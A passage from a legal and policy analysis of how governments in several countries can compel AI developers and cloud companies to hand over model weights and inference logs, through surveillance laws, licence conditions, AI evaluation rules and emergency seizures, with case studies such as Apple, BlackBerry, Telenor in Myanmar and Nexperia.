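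The Act covers almost any company whose electronic service has a user in Australia, as well as companies that supply software for such services, so an AI developer and its cloud company would probably both be covered. An agency that wanted weights or logs would still need separate authority to take them, such as a computer access warrant, which covers data held in a computer and isn't limited to messages. The notice would then require the company to help.

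The best-known safeguard is a ban on requiring a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or other electronic protection. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Breaking a processor's protection for every customer would presumably be systemic, but copying one developer's weights from one set of machines might not be, which limits how much the ban protects developers. They get more protection from the rule that a capability notice cannot require a company to build a new ability to remove its own encryption. A company that can already remove it may still have to do so under an assistance notice.

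Police have used compulsion sparingly. MLex's *Australia's federal police use decryption laws for first time, government reveals* (2025) reports that the federal police issued their first two assistance notices in the 2023–24 financial year. Disclosing a request or notice without authorisation is punishable by up to five years in prison. The secrecy also hinders the police. iTnews' *Police agencies duplicate technical requests to comms providers* reports that agencies may have made duplicate requests because they could not see one another's.

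### India and China

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act applies more readily to model weights than most surveillance laws do. It allows the central or a state government to order the interception, monitoring or decryption of any information "generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource". The Act defines information to include data, software and computer programs. Permitted grounds for an order include defence, security, public order and the investigation of any offence.

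An Indian order can go to a service provider, a user or anyone in charge of the computer, which could include the data centre's local manager. The recipient must provide access and technical assistance, and can go to prison for up to seven years for refusing. A senior home ministry official normally approves the order, and a committee of other officials reviews it afterwards. A judge is involved only if someone brings a court case, which is difficult because the recipient must keep the order confidential. The rules require service providers to decrypt only material that they encrypted or whose key they control.

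China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader still. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police or state security bodies obtain data for national security or criminal investigations. It defines data as any record of information, so it covers weights and logs.

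These articles contain no list of technical duties like the British one, and the phrase "in accordance with law" leaves room for argument about how much they require. Huawei has relied on legal opinions that the intelligence law does not bind its subsidiaries abroad. But a parent company in China can usually give its subsidiaries instructions, whether or not the law binds them. The recipient of a request can complain to the authorities about abuse, but has no realistic way to contest the request in an independent court. For foreign developers, the law may matter most when a Chinese company runs their data centre in a third country.

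### US intelligence orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States. The government can direct a provider to supply all the information, facilities or assistance that the collection needs, so it can demand both disclosure and assistance in a single directive. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but not each target. Providers can challenge a directive before that court in secret proceedings. When Yahoo fought a directive under an earlier law in 2008, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the public did not learn of the threat until 2014.

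In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider after the court had ruled that a company, reportedly a data centre operator, did not qualify. The definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications. Exceptions include homes, hotels and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the kind of company in the court case, but the text could cover a landlord with access to the server racks.

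Section 702's legal basis is currently uncertain. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, and providers must still comply. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to revive the law through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner among its supporters.

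Section 702 is well suited to obtaining inference logs but poorly suited to obtaining weights. If someone in Brazil uses a chatbot on a server in Virginia, an American provider holds a foreigner's communication. For weights, the section bars the government from targeting an American developer. The government could target a French developer with machines in Virginia, but only to obtain foreign intelligence, and it would have to treat the stored weights as part of the developer's communications. Since the government can also seek ordinary search warrants, it would probably use Section 702 for weights only if it had no evidence of a crime and thought the model itself had intelligence value.

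### The FBI's demand to Apple in 2016

The United States has also tried to make Apple undo its security. In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work. Apple handed over the data it held from the phone's online backups, but could not read what was on the phone.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. The government's main precedent was a 1977 Supreme Court decision that made a telephone company help install a device to record dialled numbers. Apple replied that the telephone company had used equipment it already had, whereas Apple would have to create a dangerous new tool.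 It estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

Later that month a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar demand in a drug case. He found that the government was seeking a power that Congress had considered but not granted. The day before the California hearing, the FBI announced that someone else might be able to open the phone. It soon unlocked the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided how much engineering the Act can require.

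The Apple dispute suggests that a US developer or cloud company would have a serious argument against an order to build a way around its own protection. The argument would be weaker if an administrator could copy the weights with existing tools, because that would be closer to the help demanded of the telephone company than to the help demanded of Apple. Apple could also fight in public with the support of other technology companies, which the recipient of a secret intelligence directive could not do.

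### Which powers cover weights

The wording of surveillance laws only partly limits them to communications, so developers may have to worry about these laws on their own behalf as well as their users'.

| Power | Who can receive an order | Independent check | Logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK interception and communications data | Telecoms and cloud companies serving the UK, including from abroad | A judge approves the notice | Yes | Poor fit |
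| UK equipment interference | The same companies, but courts can enforce notices only in the UK | A judge approves the notice | Yes | Yes |
| Australian notices | Most companies whose digital services have Australian users | None before the notice; the data need separate authority | Yes | Yes, with a suitable warrant |
| Indian section 69 | Service providers, users and anyone in charge of a computer | None in advance; officials review | Yes | Yes |
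| Chinese intelligence and data laws | All organisations and citizens | No effective one | Yes | Yes |
| US Section 702 | Communications and cloud companies, and since 2024 others with access to equipment | A court approves the programme, not each target | Yes, for foreigners abroad | Poor fit |
| US search warrant | Whoever holds the evidence | A judge approves the warrant | Yes | Yes, as evidence of a crime |

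Every power in the table covers logs. Powers written for communications, such as Section 702 and the British interception rules, fit weights poorly. Weights fit well under powers written for computers and stored information, including two surveillance powers, India's section 69 and British equipment interference. General duties to cooperate, such as China's, also cover weights because they hardly limit the subject matter.

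Even when a law's wording covers weights, a government needs permitted grounds to take them. British and American officials would have to persuade a judge that their purpose was permitted. India's grounds are broad, and its officials decide for themselves whether those grounds apply. China's are also broad, and a company there has little chance of contesting them.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

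In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that such companies can be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find these demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. It also feared that they would use its models to help Chinese military and intelligence services, or to build competing models.

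The first part of this argument applies to other countries too. An American cloud company's subsidiary in Paris is exposed to US orders through its parent, as Microsoft admitted to the French Senate. Under Section 702, the US government can secretly demand a company's cooperation, and a British notice can forbid a company to tell its customers about the notice. A French ministry could use Anthropic's reasoning to refuse American suppliers, including Anthropic.

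Anthropic could reply that companies in the United States and the UK can resist. Apple has sued the British government and won a public ruling against the government's secrecy, and the FBI failed to establish a precedent. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. American providers fight Section 702 directives in a closed court, and Apple's British users still cannot turn on ADP after almost two years of litigation. Anthropic also offers its products in India, where officials can demand decryption without a judge. Its list of countries therefore reflects which governments it trusts, as well as what their laws can compel.

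The rule also covers only customers, who can send prompts to a model but never receive its weights. The argument about legal duties would apply more strongly to the companies that own and run the data centres, because they have the machines.

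## Licence conditions: interception duties and source-code inspection

A government can make access a condition of a licence to do business in the country, instead of ordering it after a company has set up there. Telephone companies have accepted such conditions for decades, and build equipment that lets the authorities listen to calls. Some governments have required software companies to show their source code before selling to banks or ministries.

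In many countries a company can challenge an order in court, but it has little to challenge if it agreed to a licence condition when it entered the market. The company has usually built the access the condition requires before anyone uses it. If it then refuses to cooperate, the government can suspend its licence without prosecuting anyone. Unlike the recipient of a secret order, however, the company can read the conditions before it invests and decide to stay out of the market.

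In the example deployment, the cloud company's local subsidiary would normally hold the licence. The developer may never learn the licence conditions unless its contract requires the cloud company to disclose them.

### How lawful interception works

Lawful interception is access to communications that telecom companies must give the authorities under law or licence. The main American law is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which Congress passed because the FBI feared that digital networks would make wiretaps impossible. CALEA is a general statute rather than a term in each company's licence, but it too obliges companies to build access before anyone asks for a particular call. In Europe national laws and licences impose the duty, while the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes the technical standards. An interception usually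 goes like this:

1. Investigators obtain a warrant or court order for a particular person, number or account. To listen to calls in the United States, they must show a judge probable cause, and the order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it.
2. They send the order to the telephone company, where an employee checks it and enters the target's number and the end date in an administration system.
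3. That system instructs the switches and routers that carry the target's traffic to copy it. The call continues as normal.
4. The copies go to a mediation system, which converts the formats of different manufacturers into a standard one and removes anything the order doesn't cover.
5. The company sends the result through a handover interface to the investigators' monitoring centre. ETSI's version has separate channels for the paperwork, for data about the call (such as the number dialled and the time) and for what the callers said.

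Under CALEA, an interception on the company's premises may start only with lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of an employee. The company need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the key. If it fails to build the required access, a court can fine it up to $10,000 a day.

CALEA would be of little use for obtaining a model. It covers telephone companies and, since a 2005 decision by the Federal Communications Commission, broadband providers and some internet telephone services. But it exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots, and model weights are not a customer's communication anyway.

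### Direct access

In some countries the authorities have their own permanent connection to the network and choose the targets themselves, without involving the company's employee. This arrangement is called direct access. Much of the public evidence on it comes from a June 2014 report by the British telecoms group Vodafone, which covered government demands in 29 countries over the year to March 2014.

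In most of those countries, Vodafone kept full operational control of the interception equipment, according to the passage quoted by Common Dreams (2014), a US news site. In "a small number of countries", however, the law gave agencies their own link. IHRB's *Vodafone's Transparency Report*, a commentary by a think tank on business and human rights, notes that, as a result, these agencies sent Vodafone no interception demands. A count of zero demands in such a country therefore does not indicate how much surveillance took place.

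The free-expression network IFEX put the number of countries with direct access at six or more. Vodafone did not name them, partly because some laws forbid companies to reveal that such systems exist. In *Vodafone privacy report reveals state access to its networks*, an article on a socialist news site, Ingram (2014) writes that the company also feared for its licences and employees. Ingram lists Albania, Egypt, Hungary, Ireland and Qatar as countries whose laws, in Vodafone's summary, allow the authorities to demand unfettered access. These may not be the countries where Vodafone found direct access, because a law allowing the authorities to demand it does not prove that they have it.

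IAPP's *Vodafone Reveals Govts Have Direct Access to All Phone Conversations* reports that Vodafone's chief privacy officer, Stephen Deadman, called on governments to disconnect the direct links. He wanted agencies to go through the company, which could then check for a warrant. Russian law requires a judge's authorisation for a wiretap, but under the SORM system operators must install equipment that lets the security service, the FSB, intercept calls without showing them the authorisation. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that such a system is particularly prone to abuse.

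Direct access to an AI data centre could mean a connection that copies every prompt and answer to a ministry. The subsidiary would know about the connection but would receive no individual orders that it could count, challenge or report to the developer.

### BlackBerry's disputes with governments

In 2010 several governments threatened to shut down BlackBerry services because they could not read the messages. Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian company that made the phones, could not read business customers' email because those customers had their own servers and created their own encryption keys. BlackBerry Messenger, which consumers used, relied on the same key on every phone, and RIM could unscramble those messages. Much of the traffic passed through RIM's servers abroad.

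On 1 August 2010 the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing on 11 October, which would have affected about 500,000 users. Three days before the deadline it declared that the services now complied with its rules. Neither side published the terms. Saudi Arabia's regulator ordered the country's networks to block BlackBerry Messenger that August, then relented within days. Press reports attributed the change to an agreement to put a server belonging to RIM, BlackBerry's maker, in the kingdom.

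India took longer, setting a deadline of 31 August 2010 and then extending it repeatedly. In early 2011 RIM gave the authorities a way to intercept Messenger, and it later put servers in Mumbai. In 2013 India accepted a system that covered consumers' messages, email and browsing but not email on business customers' own servers. As far as the public record shows, India got access to what RIM could decrypt and dropped its demand for the rest.

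In Canada, RIM's home country, the authorities gained access to messages without threatening the company. Court records that became public in 2016 showed that the Canadian police had used Messenger's common key to read about a million messages in a murder investigation. The police would not say how they had obtained the key.

The company, renamed BlackBerry by 2015, could also credibly threaten to leave a country. That year Pakistan demanded access to all traffic from BlackBerry's business servers. BlackBerry announced that it would leave, and Pakistan dropped the demand.

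The disputes suggest that "we don't have the key" is a strong answer if it is true. A cloud company could say this about a developer's weights, but the developer, which has the key, could not. RIM also benefited because its business customers were banks and multinationals that the host governments wanted to keep. A host government that wants AI investment has a similar reason for restraint.

### Athens and Salt Typhoon

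Intruders can exploit equipment that a company installs for its own government's use. In 2004 and 2005 somebody listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several ministers. Ericsson had supplied interception functions with a software upgrade for the network's switches, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program that managed those functions and would have recorded their use.

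The intruders put hidden software on four switches and used it to turn on the switches' interception functions. When a target made a call, the switch sent a copy to one of 14 prepaid phones. In January 2005 an update to the hidden software disrupted text messages, and Ericsson's engineers found the intrusion while investigating the fault. Vodafone removed the software in March, which alerted the intruders and made them harder to trace. Greek investigators later linked some of the phones to the US embassy, and in 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a former embassy official.

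In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state-backed hackers, known in the West as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests. The hackers had also stolen many customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

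The Athens case is better evidence than Salt Typhoon that mandated access creates a danger, because the intruders could not have listened in the same way without the interception functions. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole a great deal from ordinary parts of the networks and would have done serious damage even if CALEA had never existed. Still, the wiretap systems contain a list of the people American investigators are wiretapping, which is valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November.

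### What carries over to weights

The telecom methods would work for prompts and answers with little change, since these are communications that arrive continuously. Investigators have to intercept a call while it is happening, so they need permanent equipment and a company that keeps it running, but they would need to copy a model's weights only once.

This weakens the company's main defence, which is to leave. When a telecom company shuts down its service, the calls and the eavesdropping stop, although selling the network instead may not end the eavesdropping, as critics of Telenor's exit from Myanmar pointed out. A government that has copied a developer's weights still has them after the developer leaves. The developer keeps some bargaining power because models go out of date quickly, and a government that wants the next version will again need its cooperation or the operator's.

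The security lesson of Athens applies with more force to model weights. The Athens intruders had to stay in the network for months to get what they wanted, and a mistake revealed the intrusion. An intruder who found an official route for exporting weights might need it for less than an hour. A developer should therefore resist any standing mechanism for copying weights, even one that only a trustworthy government could lawfully use. CALEA's requirement that a company employee be involved is worth adopting, preferably with an employee outside the host country.

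A host country may also have more leverage over a data centre's owner than over a phone company like RIM, which had few assets in the countries that threatened it. The economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign investor has a strong negotiating position before it builds, but the host can demand better terms once the money has been sunk into a mine or a factory. A cloud company that has spent a billion dollars on a building, cooling and power lines can't take them home, though a developer that rents capacity there can leave much more cheaply.

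A brief inspection could threaten the confidentiality of weights as much as a permanent connection does, because a single copy is enough to expose them. Software companies have long dealt with inspections.

### Source-code reviews in Russia and China

Russia requires foreign companies to submit some products for security review before they can sell them to government bodies and other sensitive customers. The reviewers, who include the FSB and laboratories accredited by FSTEC, a defence agency, look for backdoors. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM, SAP and others had let them examine source code. FSTEC had carried out 28 reviews of Western products in three years, compared with 13 between 1996 and 2013.

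The companies usually showed the code in a "clean room", where the reviewers could read it but not copy or change it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise held one such review, of its ArcSight software, at its own research centre outside Russia. The Pentagon used ArcSight to detect intrusions, and American security experts worried that the reviewers would find flaws that Russian hackers could exploit. Reuters found no proof that this had happened. Symantec stopped taking part because it considered the laboratory too close to the Russian state.

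A clean room would protect weights better than it protects source code. An inspector can remember a flaw in a program, but can't memorise a trillion numbers or learn much from looking at them. To find out what a model can do, the inspector has to run it, which doesn't require taking a copy. The weights would be at risk if the government insisted on running the model on its own machines, because it would then need a copy.

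At the end of 2014, China's banking regulator issued rules for bank technology that would have gone further. Companies that sold computer equipment and software to Chinese banks would have had to hand over source code, accept intrusive audits and build in access points for the authorities. American and European business groups and the US government protested, and China suspended the rules in April 2015. Later that year, IBM let Chinese officials look at some of its code in a controlled room, on terms that reportedly forbade copying.

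### Apple's and Amazon's local partners

China has obtained more through rules on who may run the machines. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires operators of important infrastructure to store certain data in the country, and its telecom rules restrict foreign ownership of data centres and cloud services. In November 2017, Amazon's cloud business sold the physical equipment of its Beijing service to Sinnet, the service's Chinese operator, for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). Amazon said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of this technology.

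In February 2018, Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its mainland Chinese customers to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a partner owned by the government of Guizhou province. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China, but maintained that it controlled them and had not given anyone a back door.

The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers and that the keys were in the same data centre as the data. Apple had also given up the key-storage hardware it used elsewhere, because China would not approve it. American law generally barred Apple from giving the content of accounts directly to the Chinese authorities, but the new terms made GCBD a party to the contract with customers, and the authorities could ask GCBD for it instead. The newspaper found no proof that the government had used its physical access to read data. Apple had reported giving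 China no iCloud content in earlier years, but the newspaper found that it had since provided content in nine cases.

Control of the keys is particularly important for a developer, because Apple's promise to control its keys depended on hardware in a building that others ran. If a licence requires a local partner and local key storage, the subsidiary can no longer truthfully answer a disclosure order by saying that the key is in California.

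### Trade agreements and source code

Several trade agreements ban governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access. The Trans-Pacific Partnership's successor, the CPTPP, has 12 members, including Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. Article 14.17 forbids a member to require access to source code owned by a person of another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree to disclose source code in a commercial contract.

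Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) goes further, because it is not limited to mass-market software and also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Regulators and courts may still demand code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection or court case if they protect the material from unauthorised disclosure. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has similar exceptions. All these agreements also have exceptions for national security.

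It is doubtful that the clauses protect weights. Weights are not written as code, and the USMCA defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps", whereas a weights file is a list of numbers that other software uses in its steps. A developer could reply that the numbers determine what the steps produce, and that it makes little sense to ban governments from demanding the program if they may demand its most valuable part. No trade tribunal has decided the point, and a developer could not bring the case itself because only governments can use these agreements' main dispute procedures.

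The clauses also cover few of the likely disputes. China, Russia and India belong to neither agreement, and the EU has no such agreement with the United States. In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no such clause.

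### What AI rules let authorities demand

The EU, China and the United States now all have arrangements for examining AI models, but they seek different things.

| Arrangement | Information | Test access | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 (high-risk systems) | Documents and training data | Yes | Only if other checks fail | Not named |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (general-purpose models) | Yes, under a related article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
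| Chinese filing of generative AI | Yes | Yes | Not normally | Not normally |
| US voluntary framework | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |

#### The EU

The most far-reaching of these powers concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of that part of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model if it lacks enough information to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. It may also investigate risks that the most capable models pose across the EU. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

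The Act does not mention weights here, but its implementing rules do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lists weights, source code and hosting infrastructure among the things the European Commission may request access to. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. A developer might argue in court that the regulation exceeds the Act, but the Act's open wording makes that difficult. Listing weights separately from source code also undermines the argument that trade clauses on source code already cover weights.

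The regulation allows access to weights but does not mention transferring them, and the Commission must specify the technical means of access in each decision. Evaluators could in principle work entirely on the developer's machines. But the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so it could not limit them to a chat window. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. For the developer, this resembles direct access, because it would know that the evaluators had entered its systems but not what they had done.

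Significant safeguards limit the Commission's power to request access to a model for evaluation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and outside experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission could not lawfully use this power to obtain a model for European companies. The power doesn't depend on where the model runs. A US developer that sells its model in Europe but runs it entirely in Virginia must comply, so moving the weights out of Europe would not remove the obligation.

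Article 74 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities get full access to the documentation and to the data sets used in development, as far as their tasks require. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the documents and data have failed to establish this. EU product law also lets them acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.

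Much of this has little practical effect yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary of this summer's amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says that the obligations for the main group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain products that EU safety laws already cover start in August 2028. The amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect such a developer remotely or on site, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

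#### China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. The provider describes its training data and safeguards, and tests the model on large sets of questions, many of them political. Officials also test the model.

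The filing thus mostly concerns the model's answers to Chinese users, and test access is enough to check those. But the rules also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections and to give "necessary" technical and data support. An official could try to stretch that phrase to cover weights, though China's intelligence and data laws would be a more natural basis for demanding them.

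#### The United States

The US arrangement is based on the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls for protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, and states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

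CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials later withheld key documents from a nonprofit group despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether "access" ever means a copy of the weights.

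In May the US standards agency, NIST, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its AI centre, CAISI, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow tests in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a test there would probably require a copy of the weights on a machine approved for secret work, though the government would not necessarily own that machine.

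*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public use. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the government agreed in July.

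Just Security, a law and policy journal, counters that the government could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block one. That is probably right about a formal permit, but a company has to be willing to sue. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI chose to wait a few weeks instead. The threat of losing the market worked in the United States much as it had against RIM in the Gulf, although the US government wanted to test and delay models and did not publicly ask for weights.

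*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the framework also forbids US developers to share models with foreign governments. If it does, a US developer that receives an Article 92 decision from the European Commission will have to choose between a European fine and a dispute with the US government.

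## Emergency powers, seizure and pressure on staff

A company that receives an order or accepts a licence condition still runs its own machines, and someone at the company decides whether to comply. In an emergency, a government can take over the machines or the company and make that decision itself. It can also threaten the staff, which may be quicker than a takeover.

### What a seizure gives the state

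Requisition means the state takes the use of property for an emergency and normally returns it afterwards. The US Army took over a laundry in Omaha in 1942, for example, and kept it for more than three years. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the government take temporary possession of telecom networks in a public emergency. In the UK, ministers can use the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation.

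Under temporary state management, the owner keeps its shares but the state chooses who runs the company. Expropriation permanently transfers a particular owner's property to the state, while nationalisation brings a whole company or industry into state ownership.

| Measure | Machines | Company | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | The state uses them for a time | Stays with its owner | No automatic right to them, but the state has the disks |
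| Temporary state management | The state controls them through the company | The state's manager gives the orders | Whatever the company can open |
| Expropriation | The state owns them | The state owns it only if it takes the shares | Whatever is readable on the property taken |
| Nationalisation | The state owns them | The state owns it | Whatever the company can open |

Temporary management may best suit a government that wants data, because it removes the need for a disclosure order. If the host government put its own manager in charge of the cloud company's local subsidiary, the manager could tell the staff to copy files and could ask headquarters for a key in the subsidiary's name. But the manager would have no authority over the American parent, which could cancel the subsidiary's passwords as soon as it learned of the takeover.

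### Why the usual safeguards are weakest

Emergency laws usually let the government act first and hear objections later. British emergency regulations, for instance, take effect at once and lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Judges are also reluctant to question a government's claim that the country is in danger, and under martial law the ordinary courts may have no power to intervene.

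Courts sometimes stop a seizure. President Truman took over most of the US steel industry on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on 2 June. The ruling took eight weeks, which is very fast for a case of that importance, and the owners got their mills back. A ruling after eight weeks would come far too late for a developer whose weights someone can copy in half an hour.

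### Myanmar

Soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered Myanmar's data centres before dawn on 1 February 2021, the day of the coup. According to The Japan Times (2021), they ordered technicians in Yangon and other cities to switch off the internet, and cut some wires without knowing what they were severing. They wanted to isolate the country and do not seem to have been looking for data.

The demands for data came later. Telenor, a telecoms group in which the Norwegian state owns a majority, had 18 million subscribers in Myanmar. At first it published the directives it received, including orders to block Facebook on 4 February and Twitter and Instagram a day later. On 14 February Telenor announced that it could no longer disclose the directives, and later cited the safety of its employees.

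Myanmar's military also wanted traffic data, which shows who called whom, when and from where. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norwegian telecom Telenor allegedly shared personal data with Myanmar military junta* summarises documents obtained by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. The documents indicate that Telenor handed over the traffic data of about 1,300 customers or blocked their phones. Telenor confirmed this, and the former head of its Myanmar business said the company had no choice.

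Telenor did resist live interception. All operators had to activate equipment that would let the authorities listen in, but Telenor said in September 2021 that doing so would breach Norwegian and international sanctions. It had still not activated the equipment in February 2022. By then it was trying to leave the country, having agreed in July 2021 to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million.

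Telenor's sale of its Myanmar business did not keep call records from people close to the military. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) records that the authorities would approve the sale only with local ownership. Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar company with reported military links, became the majority owner. Telenor completed the sale on 25 March 2022, and the records stayed with the business.

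Campaigners had asked Telenor to delete the records first. In Telenor's *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data and break the law*, the head of its Asian business replied that local law required the company to keep the records and that deleting them would put staff at considerable risk. Telenor's managers could not leave the country without official permission. Telenor also said, in a statement carried by the Myanmar news outlet DVB, that the data centre was in an area under martial law, where the worst penalty was death without due process.

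The consequences in Norway have continued for years. The National Contact Point handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies but is not a court. In December 2025, it found that Telenor should not have systematically put its own employees ahead of everyone else at risk. It also thought Telenor could probably have done more to reduce the danger if it had planned for its exit when it entered the market.

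In September 2026 Norwegian police made Telenor a formal suspect for complicity in crimes against humanity and searched its headquarters. The case concerns historical traffic data that Telenor's Myanmar subsidiary repeatedly gave the military regime (B.T., *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre*, 2026). The security police are separately investigating breaches of sanctions. That same week, a court allowed a class action on behalf of at least 1,253 people seeking at least 130 million kroner (Digi.no, *Myanmar-saken*). Telenor has appealed (Cedar News, *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, 2026).

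Call records resemble inference logs far more than weights, so the Telenor case is direct evidence only about logs. But a developer would face the same dilemma over deletion. Once soldiers control the area, a technician who follows an instruction from headquarters to wipe a disk risks prison or worse. A developer has to decide before any emergency what it will store in the country and who can delete it, preferably someone who doesn't live there.

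### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch government used emergency powers to keep technology in the country. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year. The public learned of it 12 days later.

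Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) reports that the minister suspected improper transfers of production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign entity linked to the chief executive. He could block or reverse company decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), but normal production continued. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and put the company's shares under outside management. Members of Nexperia's board had requested this, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

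China responded by restricting chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers warned of shortages. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, the Dutch government suspended the order. The court case continued, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company and upheld the chief executive's suspension, as Dutch News' *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports.

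The Dutch state could veto Nexperia's decisions, but there is no sign that it took a copy of the company's designs. An order in the same terms could still cause a foreign developer serious trouble, because a ban on changing the company's assets or intellectual property could immediately make it illegal to delete weights or move them abroad, even if the government had not asked for a copy. The case also shows how much a powerful home government can help. China got the ministerial order suspended in seven weeks, while the ordinary court proceedings continued.

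### Russia's temporary managers

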